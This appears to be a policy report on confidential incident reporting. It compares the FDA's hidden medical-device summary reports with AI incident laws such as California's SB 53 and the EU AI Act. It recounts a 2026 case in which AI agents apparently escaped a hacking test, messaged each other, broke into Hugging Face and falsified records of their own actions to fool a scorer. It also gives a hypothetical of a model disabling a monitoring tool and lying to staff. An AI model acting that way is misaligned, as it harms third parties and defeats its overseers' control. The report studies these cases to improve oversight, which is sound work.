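Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve their devices. In the 1990s, after scandals over unreported faults led to criminal penalties for device companies, the FDA began receiving thousands of reports a month, which about 15 staff reviewed. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, described the work as "mind-numbing" because so many reports were alike, according to Kaiser Health News' March 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

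Kessler's solution was alternative summary reporting. A manufacturer with an exemption could send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of a separate report for each event. Reviewers could scan the spreadsheet for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones.

The exemptions covered well-known problems with specific devices, often ones already described in the product's labelling. Deaths still had to be reported in MAUDE, apart from a narrow exception for some heart valves. The FDA granted 108 exemptions from 1997 onwards, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, issued in June 2019 by Shuren, the head of the agency's device centre.

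The programme began with a few devices, and Kessler recalled that the FDA published the list. The agency added surgical staplers in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. The programme later covered breast implants, defibrillators and breathing machines. Manufacturers filed 431,000 summary reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. By then the FDA no longer published the list, and it declined to give reporters a complete one.

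The "well-known" problems could be serious. In the first nine months of 2018, the programme received more than 190,000 reports of injuries and 45,000 of malfunctions, according to Kaiser Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. Anyone could request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but a reply could take two years, and people had to know the reports existed to ask for them.

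The FDA's reason for the programme also differed from NASA's. The FDA wanted to save its staff time. It wasn't offering secrecy in return for candour, because manufacturers already had a legal duty to report. The reports' absence from MAUDE was a side effect. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the spreadsheets were not in a format that MAUDE could accept.

### Staplers in 2016

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and closes the edges with staples. If it cuts a large blood vessel and fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked. He later searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar cases and said "there was nothing". But in a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

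Kaiser Health News found that MAUDE, the public database, contained few stapler reports because most went to the FDA through the summary programme instead. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the summary programme received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so fewer than 1% of the reports were public.

That comparison is accurate, but it overstates how much was hidden about surgical stapling as a whole. MAUDE listed staples separately from staplers, though experts told reporters that the two categories often covered the same problem. The FDA later added them together for an advisory panel, and Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reported the result.

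| Devices and period | Reports in MAUDE | Summary reports outside MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Staplers, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Staplers and staples, 2011–2018 | About 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

A surgeon whose stapler had just jammed would have found almost none of the reports by searching only for staplers, and about half if they had thought to search both categories.

### What people concluded from MAUDE

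Matt Baretich, a biomedical engineer who advises Denver-area hospitals on device safety and equipment purchases, regularly checked MAUDE but had never heard of summary reports. When the FDA promised to release them, Baretich wanted to go back over old searches, having perhaps "not found anything and thought there was not a problem". Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, hadn't heard of the programme either.

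The missing reports also distorted comparisons between manufacturers and gave some companies a commercial advantage over competitors that reported openly. Covidien, part of the market leader Medtronic, had an exemption for its staplers, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had never used one. Anyone who compared the two in MAUDE would have seen most of Ethicon's malfunctions and few of Covidien's. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said sales representatives could print out the public reports and not mention the rest.

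Even the FDA's own advisers sometimes saw only part of the evidence. In February 2019, the agency showed a panel 476 reports from 2017 about one type of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs. It did not mention nearly 12,000 injury reports that eight mesh makers had filed that year under a separate exemption for claims made in lawsuits. The FDA said those reports had too little detail to help the panel, but the panel couldn't judge that for itself. The omission didn't prevent the FDA from later ordering companies to stop selling that type of mesh.

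Some experts recognised the danger of staplers without seeing the hidden reports. ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on device safety, put staplers on its annual list of ten leading hazards in 2010 and 2017, according to its *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*. But none of ECRI's leading device experts knew about the summary programme, so they could not tell hospitals how many reports were missing.

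### What the FDA did next

The FDA wrote to doctors about staplers the day after the investigation appeared. It acknowledged that it had received "many more device malfunction reports" than were in MAUDE, Kaiser Health News reported. In April 2019 it proposed moving internal staplers out of its lowest-risk class, which also included tongue depressors. Its advisers agreed unanimously in May, and the change took effect in October 2021. Manufacturers now need FDA clearance before selling a new internal stapler, and must test how well it works and whether surgeons can use it correctly.

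In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last exemptions, which 13 manufacturers still held, and released the summary reports it had received since 1999. Kaiser Health News counted 5.7 million incidents. The FDA counts over six million records, but some supplement earlier reports, so the same event can appear twice.

Pharm3r, a data company, analysed the release and found that the hidden reports made up about 40% of all device reports from the previous two decades. About 44% of the devices in the hidden reports were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE, and they were more likely to have had the most serious kind of recall. These results appear in Kaiser Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*.

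ECRI then used the reports, making misuse of surgical staplers its top hazard for the following year and advising surgeons to have a backup plan in case a stapler failed. The files also recorded more than two million problems with dental implants, and an FDA official said that autumn that her office was "taking a deeper dive" into them. The FDA had held those reports for years but seems to have studied them more closely once they were public.

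### The FDA's defence

The FDA argued that the public lost little, because FDA staff had the reports and could act on them. Summaries let the 15 reviewers spend less time on familiar faults and more on new ones. That is a reasonable use of their time, and a spreadsheet may well be better than thousands of separate forms for spotting a sudden increase in faults.

The FDA was slow to act on what it knew about surgical staplers. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, counted more than 5,100 summary reports about staplers over 28 months in a 2004 article. Brown also found 112 deaths in the public reports from 1994 to 2001 and called them a "reason for concern". The agency left internal staplers in the lowest-risk class for another 17 years. In a March 2019 letter to doctors, it said it was still analysing the summary reports, which it had started receiving 18 years earlier.

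Secrecy may have made it harder for the FDA to move devices to a higher-risk class. The scientific evidence the agency relies on for such a move must be publicly available, according to FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021). Reports that outsiders could get only through a request that took two years would have been awkward to use as evidence.

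But secrecy can't explain the whole delay. In April 2019, Shuren said in *Statement from Jeffrey Shuren, M.D., J.D* that the FDA had received more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples since 2011, including 366 deaths. These were not summary reports, and the FDA could have acted on them alone. As with the helicopters near Washington, the regulator had plenty of evidence but responded slowly. The letter to doctors also came too soon after the investigation to have been purely a reaction to it, though months of questions from reporters may have hurried the agency.

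The FDA's other defence is that counts of reports can mislead, because nobody knows how often doctors use each device. Suppose surgeons use stapler A in 1,000,000 operations and report 10,000 malfunctions, and use stapler B in 50,000 operations and report 1,000. Stapler A has ten times as many reports, but stapler B malfunctions twice as often, in 2% of operations rather than 1%.

The FDA's objection is correct, but it applies to every report in MAUDE, and the agency publishes those anyway with a warning. Leaving out most of one company's reports makes the counts even less reliable. Kwazneski also didn't need a failure rate, because a surgeon who knows that staplers jam thousands of times a year has reason to keep a clamp and sutures within reach.

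### The faults of the public database

MAUDE has serious problems of its own. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report the same event, it gets four records. Many reports have blank fields, and nobody has confirmed that the device caused the harm. Many events never reach the FDA. Reports can also increase after news coverage even if the device is no more dangerous than before.

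A change in reporting rules can also make a device seem to have become more dangerous to someone who sees only the totals. Medtronic reported about 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended.

Publication also exposes companies to lawsuits. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor whose bowel leaked after surgery, decided to sue Covidien after reading about the hidden stapler reports. Covidien denies the claims. Patients also sued the breast implant maker Allergan over its use of summary reports. Companies have to pay lawyers even if some of these suits fail, and AI developers fear this kind of reaction.

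Companies do not appear to have stopped reporting after they lost the exemptions. MAUDE's files contain about 939,000 device records for 2017 and 2.9 million for 2025. Adding the 481,000 summary reports from 2017 brings that year's total to about 1.4 million, roughly half the 2025 figure. Reporting is compulsory, doctors now use more devices, and the files include duplicates, so the increase can't show that publicity has no effect on candour. But it suggests that a legal duty can keep reports coming without a promise of secrecy.

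### Faster publication since 2025

The FDA now publishes some reports much sooner. It had updated its public database for drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material) every quarter, but in 2025 it announced that it would publish those reports faster. On March 11, 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in near real time and will replace seven databases. Together, those databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run.

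The FDA planned to move MAUDE, its database of device reports, into AEMS by the end of May 2026. Its download page for device data still listed the move as upcoming when it held 1.4 million records for 2026, about half a normal year's total. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note for drug and device companies, expects the new search tools and charts to bring more questions from patients, campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers. It also warns that outsiders may take raw reports out of context. Faster publication could increase that risk because it leaves less time to find duplicates and correct mistakes.

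Some gaps remain, and faster publication doesn't help with reports that never enter MAUDE, the FDA's public database. The FDA still lets manufacturers of more than 5,600 types of device report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, though these appear in MAUDE and can't include deaths or serious injuries. *Reports Of Patients’ Deaths Linked To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar* (Jewett, December 2019) reported that the agency was still accepting thousands of death reports about heart devices in a form that kept the details from the public.

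The FDA also never added the old summary reports to MAUDE. They are in separate files on its website, so a surgeon who searches MAUDE for stapler malfunctions from 2016 will still miss nearly 10,000 of them.

### When a record looks complete

A gap in a public record does more damage when readers don't know about it, because they treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a stapler has a serious fault. A faulty stapler would attract many public reports 90% of the time, and a sound one only 10% of the time. If the engineer finds few reports, the estimated chance of a fault should drop to 10%. But if the manufacturer sends its reports elsewhere, there will be few public reports whether or not the stapler is faulty, and the estimate should stay at 50%. An engineer who doesn't know about the exemption would still lower it to 10%,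 and might buy the stapler without looking for other evidence.

The same could happen to a bank choosing between two AI coding agents. If a public register lists 40 incidents for one and 3 for the other, the second looks safer, even if its developer reports most incidents confidentially. The office that runs the register could prevent this while keeping those reports confidential, by stating next to the 3 public incidents roughly how many others the developer has filed.

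The FDA adopted a version of this in 2017, when it began requiring manufacturers with exemptions to file a "companion" report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each quarterly spreadsheet. If there had been a companion report for staplers in 2013, Kwazneski would have learned from it that thousands of malfunctions were on file and whom to ask about them.

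## AI laws that send incident reports to governments and not to the public

California was the first American state to make AI developers report serious safety incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Like the FDA's summary programme, SB 53 keeps the reports from the public, but the confidentiality rule is itself public. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, while the European Union has its own rules.

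### What California requires

The reporting rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. A report has four parts:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model.

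A developer could cover all four in two sentences: "On March 3, during internal use, one of our models switched off a monitoring tool and gave staff a false explanation. This qualifies because the model deceived us to defeat our controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe." Another developer would also need to know which tools and permissions the model had, how long staff took to notice, what caused the behaviour and what fixed it.

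Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may amend their reports but don't have to, so the office may never learn the cause of an incident if the developer finds it after filing.

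Members of the public can also file reports, so the office may get a second account of an incident, as regulators did when two bond dealers each reported the same trade. But the office has to review only the developers' reports, not the public's.

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds. SB 53 exempts incident reports from that Act, along with whistleblower reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The exemption has no end date. Exemptions from the Act generally let an agency refuse a request but don't forbid it to release information. The office that receives the incident reports could therefore probably still publish a warning based on them, though the section of SB 53 containing the exemption doesn't require it to.

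The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before passing on a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include other developers, people harmed by the incident, independent experts, or regulators in New York and the European Union.

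From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests. It is the only document required by the law that might tell other developers about an incident. If the office learns of an incident in mid-January 2027, just after finishing its first annual report, other developers might not read about it until the next one is due in January 2028. By comparison, the longest delay American regulators ever allowed in publishing the price of a bond trade was four business days. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may also have to remove most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

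The annual report could eventually contain very little. The office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if its requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option would comply with California law by following the federal rule, even if that rule did not require reports to be sent to California.

### Which incidents count

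The duty covers only critical safety incidents, and the law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour doesn't count if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

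A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a legal research institute, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. They wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, an incident that may not have been reportable.

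Before filing under the deception category, a developer has to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, whether a test was designed to produce it, and whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Answering those questions may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer shouldn't need this information before reporting, because the purpose of reporting is to produce it.

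The definition was wider in an earlier draft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before the legislature passed it. Applying both versions to hypothetical events shows what changed.

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Reportable | Not reportable |
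| An agent escapes its developer's control and destroys data worth $200,000 | Reportable | Not reportable |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no clear sign of a greater risk of catastrophe | Reportable | Not reportable |
| An agent tries to delete a company's code, and a permission check blocks it | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Lawmakers lowered the draft's threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but they also made some information confidential. The July draft required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the enacted law, they send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

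Neither version would collect many near misses. Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes near misses, so all four events in the table would count.

### How the other laws compare

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they leave out the same events. Both take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

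Illinois will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who reads a developer's internal records might find an incident that the developer never reported, so audits could partly fill the gap left by a narrow definition.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines.

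| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe in three categories; deception that shows greater catastrophic risk in the other | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
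| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm |
| Follow-up | Optional | Under the Code, an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
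| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Onward sharing | State bodies and the federal government | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
| Public output | Anonymised annual report | No regular report on incidents required |

A report under the Code also contains much more than one under SB 53. A company that signs the Code agrees to describe the chain of events, identify the model, analyse the root cause and explain what it is doing in response. The report should also include any related patterns in the company's monitoring data, such as near misses. The AI Office could then learn about near misses that would not have triggered a report on their own.

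Article 73 of the Act applies instead to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened, usually within 15 days, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. California has no such rule, so a developer there could retrain a faulty model before anyone outside could examine it.

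The EU system therefore gives regulators a fuller account of more incidents, but guarantees the public even less information than California does. Article 78 places a duty of confidentiality on officials, which goes further than exempting reports from records requests. Other developers would learn from these reports only if the AI Office chose to turn them into advice that didn't reveal anyone's secrets.

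### The reasons for secrecy and the replies to them

SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe mandatory reporting by developers as necessary to give both the government and the public timely and accurate information. But the finding about incident reports mentions only public authorities, which need prompt warning so they can respond.

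California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on access to public records. The justification in SB 53 is that incident reports may contain information whose release would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep reports confidential during the response. If police are trying to recover a model's stolen weights, for example, publishing the details could tip off the thieves. Once the response has ended, only the risk to public safety remains, and it is much greater for some reports than for others. An exemption that covers every report forever is far broader than this reasoning supports.

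Cybersecurity similarly justifies withholding the method of an attack until developers fix the weakness, and sometimes for longer if other systems share it, but it does not justify withholding the date of the incident or the type of failure.

Trade secrets can last much longer than a security flaw, so a delay may not be enough to protect them. Redaction would work better, and SB 53 already allows it in the frameworks that large developers must publish to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Lawmakers could have applied the same procedure to incident reports. Developers would have had little to redact, since a "short and plain statement" need not contain any secrets.

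Arnold and Llerena, the law's most detailed critics on this subject, don't object to confidentiality itself. They think developers need clear assurances about their intellectual property, and they would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. They criticise what the reports contain, which events they cover and where they go.

According to Arnold and Llerena, a useful report would cover how hard it was for the model to escape its test environment, what instructions and incentives it had, and whether it had fewer safeguards than the models on sale to the public. It would also cover how long the developer took to detect and stop the problem, and whether anything similar had happened before. Agencies can't predict every question that a new kind of incident will raise, so Arnold and Llerena would give them power to write more detailed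 rules and to investigate after a serious event.

They would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Candidates include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. They would pay particular attention to models that developers use internally but have not released, since these are often more capable and may have fewer safeguards. Officials could stop requiring reports of a type of event as they came to understand it. This resembles the FDA's argument for summarising well-known faults, so the office would need to tell the public when it dropped a category.

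Arnold and Llerena's proposed test, "likely to change what people believe", is harder to apply than "caused an injury", and a developer that tests its models carefully could find something unexpected every day. To limit the burden, they would ask for little detail about most events and replace some individual reports with periodic ones. They also warn against tying the duty to a developer's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum standards for those assessments, since a developer could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

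Arnold and Llerena's argument for sharing reports is partly economic. Most of the work in a report is gathering the information, so passing it to someone who can use it takes little more. If the report stays with a state agency that has few powers, the developer has done that work and hardly anyone benefits. They criticise some states' limits on sharing assessments of internal use, giving the example of information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They would send more of it to allied countries and to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows exchanges with foreign regulators, so an American agency that signed a confidentiality agreement could learn about incidents reported in Europe.

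They would also let governments inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. These warnings would help other developers most directly, because they could check their own systems for the same fault while it still mattered. A report that California sends to the federal government doesn't help those developers unless federal officials share the lesson with them.

### What a legal duty changes

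Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, and many would probably stop if the FAA could use their reports against them. California requires frontier developers to report, so the simplest argument for secrecy, that nobody would report without it, is much weaker for AI incidents than for aviation. The FDA's experience also weakens that argument, since device companies kept filing reports after they lost their exemptions.

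A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this fine. METR's *frontier ai regulations*, a guide by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the same $1 million limit for developers that break their own safety frameworks.

For a large company, $1 million is very little. Suppose that news of an incident would cost a $10 billion developer 2.1% of its value, or $210 million, the average loss after a security breach in the estimate cited earlier. Suppose also that a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out, and that a confidential report has a 5% chance of leaking. The developer's expected losses are then:

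- $210 million if it reports and the state publishes the report;
- $21.1 million if it conceals the incident, which is 10% of the $210 million loss plus the $1 million fine;
- $10.5 million if it reports in confidence.

A developer that cared only about money would conceal the incident under a public system and report it under a confidential one. Public reporting would be cheaper than concealment only if the fine exceeded $1.89 billion.

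Secrecy is probably less necessary than these figures suggest, because most companies obey laws even when the fines are modest, and a cover-up usually does more damage than the original event. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks, which makes incidents harder to conceal. But the calculation shows that a legal duty can't entirely replace confidentiality when the penalty for ignoring it is so small. California could narrow the difference by raising the fine or making hidden incidents easier to discover.

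A developer can also lawfully avoid reporting by concluding in good faith that a model's deception did not show "materially increased" catastrophic risk. It would have a stronger reason to reach that conclusion if reports were public, so confidentiality might help a little, though a clearer definition would help more. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that hid one could claim that it never noticed. Auditors can't disprove the same excuse in Laube and Böhme's model.

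#### Detail and candour

It is much easier for a law to make a developer file a report than to make the developer be frank in it. "A model interfered with a monitoring process during internal use" might satisfy the law without giving the reader any useful information. A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that an engineer might explain the mistake more openly if customers and plaintiffs' lawyers weren't going to read the explanation.

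SB 53 is badly designed to encourage candour. NASA keeps pilots' names from the FAA because the FAA can punish pilots, but California's attorney general both enforces SB 53 and can see the reports. The section on reporting also doesn't stop anyone from using the reports in court. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, most physicians said that such protection would make them more likely to report. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but such an exemption doesn't usually prevent the other side in a lawsuit from demanding the same document. The exemption therefore hides reports from journalists, researchers and rival developers, but leaves the developer exposed to the attorney general and opponents in lawsuits, the readers it probably fears most.

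How much other developers learn also depends on what the reports contain. In the break-even example at the beginning of this report, a legal duty brought in 70 of every 100 incidents when reports were published, and other developers used the lessons from 90% of those, or 63. If confidentiality raised reporting to 80 but California's annual summary passed on only one lesson in ten, other developers would learn from 8 incidents. However, the 90% assumes that published reports are worth reading. If only a fifth of California's short statements contained a usable lesson, publishing all 70 would let other developers learn from 14 incidents. That is more than 8 but far fewer than 63, so publishing the present reports would help much less than publishing better ones.

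Lawmakers could improve these laws by splitting each report in two. The four items that SB 53 already requires could become a public notice, with redactions where necessary. A second, confidential part could contain the technical account that the EU's Code calls for, and the state would promise not to use it to impose a fine. Lawmakers would have to exclude deliberate misconduct from that promise, as the FAA does. The public would then know that an incident had happened, and the developer would have less reason to be vague about its cause.

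### Proposals to change the law

Nobody outside the government can count the reports that California has received, and the state's first annual summary, which isn't due until January 2027, may be short. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had broken out of test environments, but none of these events triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. By November, models had escaped and exploited weaknesses on other organisations' platforms in dozens of cases, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the law had covered even half of these cases, the state would have had substantial evidence.

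OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. That would partly solve the problem of developers missing incidents because they don't look for them.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow, however. It fits the incident that had just embarrassed the company, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The word "could" might bring in some near misses. But the definition would probably exclude an agent that destroyed a customer's files without reading or leaking anything secret, or one that deceived its own developer.

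In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state review of the law. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to consider defining critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18, after taking advice from four outside experts.

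The agency recommends expanding the reporting of incidents to government agencies and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. The agency also recommends extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents developers never reported.

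A 48-hour deadline would help officials respond to an emergency, but it could make the reports even less detailed, since few developers will understand a complicated failure within two days. In July, Arnold and Llerena had proposed keeping rapid reporting for the most severe incidents and allowing more time for many others. If an urgent report would interfere with fixing the problem, the developer would send a simple notice first and a full account later. The two proposals are compatible if California requires the follow-up report, as the EU's Code does for its signatories.

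The agency also wants independent auditors to examine developers throughout the training and use of their models. If those auditors had their own duty to report incidents, they could give the state a second source of information about incidents, which it currently lacks. But they would need to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The agency suggests that California consider assigning auditors to developers itself instead of letting developers hire them.

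In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe the law as a bargain, first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims. On incident reporting, the state has so far trusted companies much more than it has checked them. Few people could do this checking. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. These moves are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they are a good reason for the office to publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

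Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). In the same collection of responses, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote that the recommendations on incident reporting were close to what he would have proposed, but that a lot would depend on the legislation's wording.

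If a new law widens the definition but keeps the current exemption and list of recipients, California will collect more evidence about AI failures, and other developers will still have to wait for an annual summary to learn anything from it.

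## Three AI disclosures of 2026 and who learned from them

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a notice within days, and the company that ran the agents followed five days later, so other AI developers didn't have to wait for California's annual summary to learn about the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but withheld the details.

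### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. It announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agent. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software use an account.

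On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

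| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used the internet without permission and left each other messages | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, and they advised that the test could continue | OpenAI's on-call security staff |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI repaired an internal service that agents had overloaded, then resumed testing | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders did not realise how the agents were communicating |
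| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face published its notice | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI published its statement | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published separate investigations | The public |
| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | The public |

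Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence, much as the FAA and the Army did before the collision near Washington. A duty to report to the government might not have helped in June, because OpenAI didn't yet understand what it would have been reporting.

Hugging Face's notice reached OpenAI quickly but didn't lead it to suspect its own agents. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network, and they continued until an internal alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The notice may have helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack, but the two companies confirmed the connection privately.

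### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the attack soon after it became public. Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and it raised three questions:

- Did the agents deceive OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring? Possibly. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
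- Did this happen outside a test designed to produce that behaviour? Arguably. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against an assigned target and did not expect an attack on a real company.
- Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? This is the hardest to establish, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena found the answer unclear. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state believed the reporting threshold had not been met.

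Evidence on the first question appeared a month later. OpenAI had let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine records of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could still disagree about whether they had deceived OpenAI. The public has this evidence only because OpenAI invited outsiders to study an incident that, in the state's view, the company had no duty to report.

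### What other people added

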